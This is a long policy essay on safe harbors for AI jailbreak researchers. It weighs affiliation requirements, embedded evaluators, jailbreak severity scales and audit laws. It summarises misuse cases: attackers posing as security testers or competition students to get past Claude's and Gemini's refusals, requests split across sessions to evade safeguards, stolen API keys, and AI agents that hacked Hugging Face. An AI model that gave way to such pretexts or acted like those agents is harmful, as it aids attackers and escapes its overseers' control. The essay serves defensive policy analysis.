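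The private programmes usually keep their results confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants also have to give their name, affiliation and experience, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026). People without an affiliation may still be eligible, but having to give a name could put off someone who has spent years under a pseudonym, even if the reward were doubled.

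CERT/CC advises companies to avoid such agreements where possible, because many finders dislike the legal entanglement and will be less likely to report. That advice concerns software flaws in general. OpenAI has a much better reason for secrecy with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, because both the prompt and the answers it produces could help an attacker. Once OpenAI has fixed the flaw, it has less reason to keep the findings secret permanently.

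The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed falls between the two positions, because it usually lets researchers publish after 90 days. That would suit an academic who needs a paper, and probably a hobbyist who wants credit. It would not suit Pliny, who hopes jailbreaks will convince people that guardrails are "relatively fruitless" and should be removed. Giving the developer three months to repair the guardrail would defeat that purpose. It is unknown how many unaffiliated finders think like Pliny and how many are more like Kuszmar, and the outspoken ones are much easier to count.

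## What does an affiliation requirement screen out?

An affiliation requirement probably keeps out most malicious applicants, along with a much larger number of honest ones. Whether it is justified depends on how much the protection would add to what a malicious person can already do. A promise not to sue adds very little, so the requirement would prevent little harm. Removing a model's safeguards can add a great deal, so the case for checking affiliation is much stronger there.

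### What an institution offers

Suppose a developer's monitoring flags a customer who has spent the evening asking a model about toxins. If the account belongs to a university laboratory, the developer can call the head of department to ask whether the project is real, but it has no one to call about a customer with a free e-mail address.

Longpre and colleagues rely on this kind of phone call in their sketch of a technical safe harbor. Researchers would register before starting work. They would give their names, their API key, proof of affiliation, the forbidden topics they meant to test and a timetable. If monitoring flagged an account that nobody had registered, the company could suspend it. For a registered account, the company would ask three things:

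- whether the account is affiliated with a recognised academic or research institution;
- whether the forbidden prompts fit the stated plan and dates;
- whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing early.

A company that still had doubts could suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor or organisation. If the researcher appealed, the company could ask the department's leaders whether they stood by the work. Longpre and colleagues expect that this "would likely rule out the vast majority of malicious actors", though they give no data.

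The sketch is stricter than their plan to let partner organisations grant access, because that plan would let a partner vouch for a hobbyist. Under the sketch, an independent researcher would fail the first test unless an organisation such as EleutherAI took them on.

Institutions can also expel students or dismiss employees who misuse a model, whereas a pseudonymous user can switch to another pseudonym. If a developer sues, a university can pay damages that a hobbyist can't, which gives the university a reason to supervise its staff. Some laboratories already have secure storage for dangerous results. And a company that gets thousands of applications in a week can check them against a list of approved institutions far more quickly than it can investigate each applicant.

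Some of this supervision is limited in practice. University ethics boards mainly review research on human participants, so they may never review a project that consists of typing prompts, and few supervisors know what their students run outside working hours. But a malicious applicant would still have to attach their real name and career to the work, which would presumably deter most of them.

Without such a check, a malicious user could exploit a safe harbor in two ways. Someone caught extracting weapons advice could claim they were red teaming and about to report it. Or they could register as a researcher in advance and get an account that monitoring staff leave alone. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider participation outweigh any added misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree, and they ask for more empirical analysis. The evidence so far is mostly individual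 cases.

### Attackers with no affiliation

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that sold ways to get forbidden material from AI services. Jailbreak finders usually give such methods away. Members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, collected login credentials that customers of AI services, including Microsoft's, had left exposed online. They used the credentials to enter those customers' accounts and alter what the services would do. Then they resold the access with detailed instructions for making forbidden material, such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

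Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, treats Microsoft's claims as allegations.

If the allegations are true, no safe harbor described so far would have covered the group, because its members used other people's accounts, sold what they found and reported nothing. But an affiliation requirement wouldn't have stopped them, because they never applied for anything. They entered the accounts of legitimate customers, many of which could probably have passed any check on their standing.

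Stolen credentials also recur throughout Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks on a key stolen from a victim. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives the thief both free computing and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name.

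The thief therefore borrows the owner's affiliation too. If developers tolerated forbidden prompts from university accounts, those accounts would become more attractive to steal.

None of these attackers had a safe harbor, and neither did many others. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Attackers who invent one

Attackers already claim to be researchers, although so far they have mostly made this claim to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was helping with defensive tests. Fortune (2025) reported that they used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

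Google has seen people pose as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in hacking competitions, to get answers that Gemini would otherwise refuse to give. One of them asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system, and Gemini declined. When the attacker presented the same task as a competition exercise, Gemini helped. The attacker kept up the story for several weeks, according to Google's fuller account of the case.

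These cases support requiring proof of affiliation. A model in a chat can't easily verify where someone works, but staff who asked for a work e-mail would catch the less careful liars. An open safe harbor that required no proof would invite the same false claims.

Better-funded liars use the routes where proof is easiest to fake. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, over more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the pathways it calls "most commonly exploited" for setting up fraudulent accounts. It doesn't say how many accounts came through each. The accused companies wanted training data, not jailbreaks, but the same false credentials could be used to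 get safe harbor protection.

The better the terms a developer offers to institutions, the more effort people will put into looking like one. An affiliation requirement turns away a hobbyist who honestly leaves the "institution" box blank but may let through a fraud who fills it in.

### Attackers who have one

Some attackers don't need to invent an affiliation. Anthropic's threat report describes a group in China's Hunan province that targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, hospitals and government agencies. Two members were undergraduates in computing and communications at a Chinese university. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive operations job at another. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

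Requiring a university e-mail address would not have stopped these students. Anthropic's rules already excluded them because it doesn't sell access in China, but they used Claude anyway.

In another case, Anthropic linked a user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. That person used Claude to build software for deciding which of an opponent's air defences to suppress first, and at one point set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user's affiliation was real, and it was also the reason for concern. Any list of acceptable institutions has to separate laboratories that a developer trusts from those that work for a hostile army, and this is a political judgement that can't be made by checking an e-mail domain.

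A good record of finding bugs doesn't guarantee good intentions. One of the ShinyHunters extortionists claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. A programme that vetted people by their past findings might have counted those payments in that person's favour.

When a company admits only organisations, individuals may still get in, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, says that a few people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked as, or for, a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was by using that person's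 access and leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. They reportedly kept using the model but launched no cyberattacks with it, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

When an institution is approved as a single applicant, everyone who works there can come in with it. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". This leak came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, not one of the 40 companies, but his reasoning is sound. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that nobody does is about 5%.

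Nobody can calculate from these cases how often affiliated and unaffiliated people misuse AI, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations for its report, and a company can only describe the misuse it catches. The cases make it hard to believe that an affiliation requirement stops every malicious applicant, though it may still stop most.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for protection and 2% of them are malicious. Suppose also that 60% of the honest applicants have an affiliation, while only 10% of the malicious ones have one, real or forged. These numbers are invented.

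| | Applicants | Admitted under the requirement | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 980 | 588 | 392 |
| Malicious | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The requirement works well as a filter if we look only at the people admitted to the programme. It stops 90% of the malicious applicants and reduces their share of those admitted from 1 in 50 to 1 in 295.

The requirement excludes 392 honest applicants and 18 malicious ones, or about 22 honest applicants for each malicious one. It is therefore worthwhile only if admitting a malicious applicant does more than about 22 times as much harm as admitting an honest one does good.

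Twenty-two is not an especially high threshold, since one criminal can easily do more damage than 22 hobbyists do good. But the figure changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Honest people turned away | Malicious people turned away | Harm needed to justify the requirement, in honest people's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 392 | 18 | 22 |
| 10% of applicants are malicious | 360 | 90 | 4 |
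| 0.2% of applicants are malicious | 399 | 1.8 on average | 222 |
| Half the malicious applicants have or forge an affiliation | 392 | 10 | 39 |
| Five of the honest people turned away are each worth 100 ordinary finders | 392, worth 887 ordinary finders | 18 | 49 |

The share of malicious applicants matters most in this table, and a developer has some influence over it through what the programme offers. A programme that offers little of use to criminals will attract few of them, while one that offers unmonitored accounts could attract many. An affiliation requirement might therefore be wasteful for the first programme and sensible for the second.

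The last row covers the case where a few finders produce far more than the rest. The bar more than doubles if five of the 392 are exceptional, but it stays near 22 if all the exceptional finders have university jobs. So far, contest results don't show which is closer to the truth.

Malicious applicants also vary in how much harm they would do. Most of the 18 might do nothing worse than generate obscene stories, while one could be planning a serious attack. The relevant measure is the average harm across all 18, which a single catastrophic case can dominate.

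Biological weapons are the obvious example. Suppose each honest applicant's work is worth $10,000 to the public and an engineered pandemic would cost $1 trillion. Turning away 392 honest people then costs the public $3.92 million. The requirement is worth it if admitting each malicious person would raise the chance of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 4.6 million. No one can measure a risk that small, so a cautious developer could defend the requirement without any evidence that an applicant had come close to building a weapon.

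But honest finders may also prevent a pandemic by reporting a jailbreak before a terrorist uses it. If that is the main value of their work, the trillion dollars is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The requirement is then worthwhile only if one malicious applicant raises the chance of a pandemic more than 22 times as much as one honest applicant lowers it. A developer that counts the catastrophes caused by the people it admits, but not those they prevent, will always favour exclusion.

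### Only the added harm counts

This calculation must count only the harm that protection adds. If a malicious person would have done the same damage without a safe harbor, refusing them one does not prevent it.

Anthropic's draft severity scale already applies this kind of subtraction to jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and a jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating whatever the model produced. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would get the lowest rating.

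Developers could assess protection in the same way. Suppose a malicious person with a safe harbor would do 100 units of harm, where one unit equals the good an honest finder does. If the requirement prevented all of that harm, it would be worthwhile, because 100 is far above 22. But if that person would do 95 units of harm anyway, with a stolen key or a jailbreak copied from a forum, turning them away prevents only 5, and the requirement does more harm than good.

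The same subtraction applies to honest people, which critics of affiliation requirements sometimes overlook. Pliny has spent years jailbreaking models without any promise of protection. If the average honest finder would do 80% of the same work unprotected, turning them away loses only a fifth of that work. The 392 honest people are then worth about 78 units and the 18 malicious ones about 90, so the requirement comes out slightly ahead again.

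Real attackers can get quite far without research protection or a researcher's account. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, because its members hid the purpose of the work and spread it over many sessions. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

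That may be less true of the newest models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models. Their safeguards may have kept attackers out, or attackers may not have had enough time with them. If the safeguards are the reason, fewer malicious people can now jailbreak a model unaided, so any protection that helped such people jailbreak one would add more harm than it would have in 2023.

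The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on the model's ability. Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Even a complete jailbreak of such a model would add almost nothing to the chance of a pandemic. Anthropic describes its current models as more capable, so the biological case for caution is stronger now than when Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal.

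### Immunity and deeper access

A promise not to sue adds the least harm, because it gives a malicious person no new ability. They have the same model with the same safeguards, and the company can still close their account. They gain only a possible defence in court, and to use it they would have to show that they had followed the rules.

Longpre and colleagues cite an argument from Abdo and his co-authors, who wrote the earlier proposal on social media research. The argument is that a safe harbor enables no additional malicious use, because a court can check the researcher's conduct afterwards.

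That is nearly right, but an attacker could report one jailbreak as cover and keep a better one for private use, much as the extortionist claimed to collect bounties from the companies they were robbing. The promise would cover only the reported work, but a company might struggle to prove that the rest existed. Microsoft's lawsuit allowed it to seize a website quickly and to learn more about people it couldn't yet name. A defendant could also slow such a case down by claiming to be a researcher, although someone who had been selling access wouldn't keep up the claim for long.

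An affiliation requirement does little about either problem, because a court can learn more about people's intentions from what they did than from who employs them.

Protection from suspension adds more harm because it gives a malicious user more time. Anthropic might normally catch someone after a week of forbidden prompts and close the account. If the account were labeled as research, staff might let the prompts continue for months.

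How much that time is worth depends on how easily the attacker can replace an account. One of the reseller networks in Anthropic's report on copying ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as the company banned them. A promise not to suspend accounts would help such a network much less than a lone beginner with one credit card, whose project might end with a ban. Protection would therefore help amateurs more than professionals, and an affiliation check is also better at stopping amateurs because they are less able to fake an employer. This is the best argument for requiring an affiliation for account protection, but it is weaker if the developer keeps monitoring protected accounts and compares their prompts with the research plan.

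Deeper access is different because an approved user no longer needs a jailbreak if the developer switches off the classifiers. A malicious person with no skill at jailbreaking would get more from an unfiltered copy of Fable 5 than the experts who attacked it before its launch did. Almost all the harm that person did with it would not have happened without the access.

The 22-to-1 bar is much easier to meet here. A developer has good reason to want an organisation it can identify, inspect and sue, and the Mythos leak suggests the developer should also want to know which people inside the organisation will use the model.

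Excluding hobbyists from deeper access also loses fewer jailbreak findings than excluding them from a safe harbor, because someone looking for ways past a classifier needs the classifier switched on. An unfiltered model can help a tester judge how dangerous a full answer would be, but a company can make that judgment itself, as Anthropic does in its bounty.

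## What happens to oversight when mainly institutions are protected?

Protecting mainly institutions gives AI companies more control over who examines their models and what the public hears about the results. In 2026 Anthropic let a few outside evaluators see far more than any hobbyist could, but it chose those evaluators itself. It is also drafting a scale with other large companies for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Unaffiliated finders can publish without a company's approval, so they could matter to oversight even if they find fewer jailbreaks than institutions do.

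### Examiners who hope to be invited back

A company can influence its examiners without threatening anyone. Suppose a developer gives ten research groups protected accounts and renews them every year. One group publishes an embarrassing jailbreak in March and loses access in December, officially because of a staff shortage. The other nine can't tell whether that was the real reason, so some pick a milder topic the next year. The company can also answer complaints from unapproved critics by saying that independent groups have already tested the model.

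Longpre and colleagues wanted outside bodies to choose the researchers because conflicts of interest arise when nobody independent selects the auditor, and they cite Moore and colleagues (2006) on this point. They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute and a dozen other civil society groups, who said that companies can't be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework".

A short list of partners can also miss some kinds of flaw entirely. Longpre and colleagues cite Costanza-Chock et al. (2022) on the problems caused by poor representation of some groups among auditors, and on the risk that a company's own safety team is too small or too uniform to represent users around the world. For example, outside researchers led by Zheng-Xin Yong found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training data, which a team of English speakers might not have looked for. Yong was at Brown University,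 however, so an affiliation requirement would have let him in, though a list of ten favoured partners might not have.

The clearest evidence that dependence affects examiners comes from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. In 2026 they investigated how AI agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

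OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two organizations edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

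They were honest to admit this, and their conclusions may be entirely right. A hobbyist with no future invitations at stake would not have faced the same pressure, but would also never have seen the transcripts.

Money can create a similar dependence. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford to lose a contract, but smaller evaluators may not be able to. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

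Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would set up. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its whole income, although it would still depend on the industry. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation itself, the safety community's flagship project, has ended up helping the AI companies.

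### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed the idea within days. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

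Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

A week later Anthropic announced three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

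| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Anything, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute | None |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Much the same as the second level | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can complain about a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

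SecureBio has less freedom. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review, so SecureBio has to earn the right to publish freely by writing a report that needs Anthropic's approval. A probation period is reasonable for people who will handle dangerous biological information, but it also gives a new evaluator a strong reason to be agreeable at first.

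According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to have deep expertise, including an understanding of how an evaluation can go wrong. They must also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. A skilled hobbyist could meet the requirements for expertise and independence, but every evaluator Anthropic has named is an organisation.

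Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Another is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather have the six than not.

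Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, no matter how good their formal access is.

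More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter saying that evaluators need, at a minimum, control of their own findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September also includes independent evaluation but does not specify how companies should arrange it.

### Audit laws

A law could stop companies from deciding whether anyone examines them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by "qualified third parties" covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

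State legislators have taken up parts of this idea. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, deals with required audits, and California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A required audit prevents a developer from refusing all scrutiny, and a public registry could make it easier to see who does the audits. But the developer can still hire a lenient auditor unless someone else chooses.

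Neither kind of rule helps people who test a model uninvited. They would still need a safe harbor. An auditor checks a company's claims under a contract and may never try to jailbreak anything. Whether jailbreak finders could become auditors would depend on what "qualified" means. An exam or a record of past findings could admit them, but requiring insurance and a compliance department would effectively require an affiliation.

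### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

In the summer of 2026, companies also began to write the standard for judging jailbreaks. After the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. In July it published an early version, the four-axis Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and invited comments from academia, civil society, government and the rest of the industry.

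| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
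| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The four scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

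Anthropic would let a developer raise the calculated level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but never lower it. The rule applies only after someone has scored the four axes, so a company that wanted to play down an embarrassing finding could still give it low scores.

Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0. The US government had treated the same jailbreak as a national security threat, but Katie Moussouris and many other security experts thought the government had overreacted. A low rating can therefore be correct even when it benefits the company that gives it.

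The fourth axis, discoverability, has the most direct consequences for people who publish. Theo's jailbreak gets the full score because he posted it. If a researcher at a large company had found the same technique and reported it privately, it would score zero, provided Anthropic considered her trustworthy.

There is a good reason for the difference, since more attackers can use a technique once it is public. CNAS reached a similar view independently of the AI companies and published its own proposal four days before Anthropic's first outline. The proposal's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion. A jailbreak rates higher for diffusion when more people can obtain or reproduce it.

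However, Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, and to start fixing the most severe jailbreaks immediately. A public finding would score higher than an otherwise identical private one, and might be fixed sooner. Someone who has waited weeks for a reply to a private report, as Dave Kuszmar did with Time Bandit, would then have another reason to publish.

Anthropic also doesn't define a "trusted reporter". If trust depends on past conduct, Mara would probably earn it through her 30 private reports. If it depends on belonging to a known organisation, her silence might count for less than an Amazon employee's, even though neither had told anyone else. The rule is unclear for simple techniques too. Anthropic described Amazon's jailbreak as relatively simple, which points to a high score, but the score would fall to zero if a trusted reporter kept the jailbreak confidential.

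The scale covers only cybersecurity, so someone who shows that a model gives biased answers or encourages self-harm can't get a rating. Anthropic also says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt isn't a cybersecurity risk, and publishes those prompts itself. The supposed system prompt that Pliny posted after Fable 5's launch would therefore not count on the scale.

Companies would have a conflict of interest in running such a scale, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). The article compares this to software vendors keeping their own vulnerability scores, as some do. It favours moving the work to a body such as OWASP, an industry organisation for software security that is developing a broader scale called AIVSS. The founding members of AIVSS include the article's author, representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and people from government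 agencies and MIT, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

Resilient Cyber also criticises severity scores in general. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, but Anthropic's four axes don't record where the model is deployed. Software security had the same problem with CVSS, the scoring system that inspired Anthropic's. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines.

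CNAS wants the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. That would take the rating away from the developer. However, the two agencies would also authorise public disclosure, so a finder might have to wait for officials instead of a company. The government's handling of Fable 5 doesn't suggest that officials would always judge severity better than developers.

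### What institutions do better

Institutions can examine internal systems that outsiders, however talented, can't reach by typing prompts into Claude or ChatGPT. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and, in March 2026, reported several new vulnerabilities. METR and a Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week test at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October.

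Institutions can also check a company's claims against private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where private evidence had affected their conclusions, so that readers could see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

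The best-equipped testers also have the advantage of speed. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to CNAS. As a government body, the Institute doesn't rely on OpenAI for income.

Some findings also need to stay secret for longer than a hobbyist might want. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold details such as jailbreak insights and data on dangerous weapons. An organisation can set rules for this and train its staff to follow them, but it can also become a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an API key, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

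Institutions also don't always protect each other. Amazon's findings reached the White House even though the company had invested in Anthropic. A large company has the staff to test a competitor or supplier, and sometimes a commercial reason to report what it finds. It might also exaggerate for the same reason, so it helped that Moussouris could read the report.

Amazon's example supports letting institutions test models, but not protecting only institutions. Amazon has plenty of lawyers and would survive a suspended account, so it needed a safe harbor much less than Mara does.

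### Whose findings change what companies do

Embarrassing a company in public may sometimes work better than reporting to it. In March 2024 Borhane Blili-Hamelin, one of Longpre's co-authors, said in ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* that the only findings with any impact were "'gotcha' moments". OpenAI is a partial exception, because it widened its policy after seeing a private draft of the safe harbor proposal, but it did so for a group drawn mostly from well-known universities.

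Public pressure can also make a company more hostile to researchers. According to Longpre and colleagues, after Reid Southen published his copyright findings, Midjourney changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action against people who did such research.

Fable 5 offers the best comparison between insiders and outsiders. Amazon's researchers got past safeguards that Anthropic's staff and the testers it chose had already attacked at length. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique.

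The insiders may have already known about the gap Amazon found and accepted it, since Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. The government had also taken the model offline by then, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to fix even a minor flaw, so Amazon's report alone might have changed nothing.

The public record contains no clear case in which a company ignored a flaw reported by its approved testers and then acted when a hobbyist reported the same one, but that record leaves out most of what insiders find and fix. Finding such a case would require the testers' private reports, which their contracts may prevent them from publishing. When an unaffiliated finder posts a jailbreak, anyone can compare the dated post with the company's response.

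## Which other conditions could take the place of affiliation?

Developers could protect everyone who behaves well, and check in advance only those who want weaker safeguards or want to test the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of this checking for their cybersecurity programmes, which admit people without an employer, but neither company promises to keep an ordinary jailbreak finder's account open. No condition, including affiliation, works well when someone publishes a working jailbreak immediately.

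### Judging conduct afterwards

The fullest argument for ignoring credentials is *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), which Alex Abdo and four co-authors wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It concerns research on social media, where companies such as Facebook forbid automated data collection and research accounts. The paper's draft bill would protect "any person" whose project is meant to inform the public, reasonably protects users' privacy and doesn't materially burden the platform.

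Abdo and colleagues base protection on the project rather than the person's profession, for four reasons. People without formal credentials do much of the useful work. "Researcher" is hard to define, and "journalist" is harder. A company or government could use the definition to exclude its critics. A narrow definition might also violate the First Amendment. The first three reasons apply almost unchanged to jailbreaking, but the fourth concerns legislators, not a company writing its own rules.

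Before starting a project, researchers decide for themselves whether it meets the conditions for protection, and they have to convince a court only if the company sues. This arrangement is hardest on researchers who have no employer to pay for a lawyer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel suggest an easier standard, under which a company should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules for testers. The company would then have to find a violation, whereas the draft bill requires the researcher to show that there wasn't one.

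The bill would not have stopped companies from suspending researchers' accounts. In 2020, Facebook told two researchers at New York University, Damon McCoy and Laura Edelson, to stop using a browser plug-in that let volunteers share the advertisements they saw. They refused, and Facebook suspended their accounts despite their affiliation. A defence in court would not have restored the accounts.

In 2018 the Knight Institute proposed a voluntary safe harbor to Facebook, which refused after several months, claiming that it couldn't tell good-faith uses from bad ones. An AI developer should find the distinction easier to make because it can compare a person's prompts with what that person reported.

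The US Department of Justice also looks at conduct. Under its 2022 policy, good-faith security research must avoid harm, and the results must serve mainly to make systems or their users safer. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

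Under a less famous part of the policy, the Department of Justice does not bring federal charges just because someone broke an access restriction in a website's terms or used a pseudonym on a social network that bans them. This part probably matters more to jailbreak finders, because a hobbyist who jailbreaks a model from their own account can point to it without claiming to be a researcher.

The DOJ's charging policy does not protect against civil claims under the CFAA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*. State anti-hacking laws are a further risk, and some are broader than the federal law, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022).

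Read literally, the department's definition of research also leaves out many hobbyists. It covers people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, but most of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed were jailbreaking for fun or out of curiosity. A new rule could avoid this problem if it were based on what people did with a jailbreak, regardless of why they looked for it.

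Portugal has changed its criminal law to protect individuals who help to identify vulnerabilities in good faith, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. The change, Decree-Law 125/2025, came into force on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The conditions again concern conduct. Researchers may look only for flaws they did not create, and must disclose them properly (Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*). They also have 10 days after a flaw is repaired to delete any data they obtained, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Germany's justice ministry drafted a similar law in November 2024.

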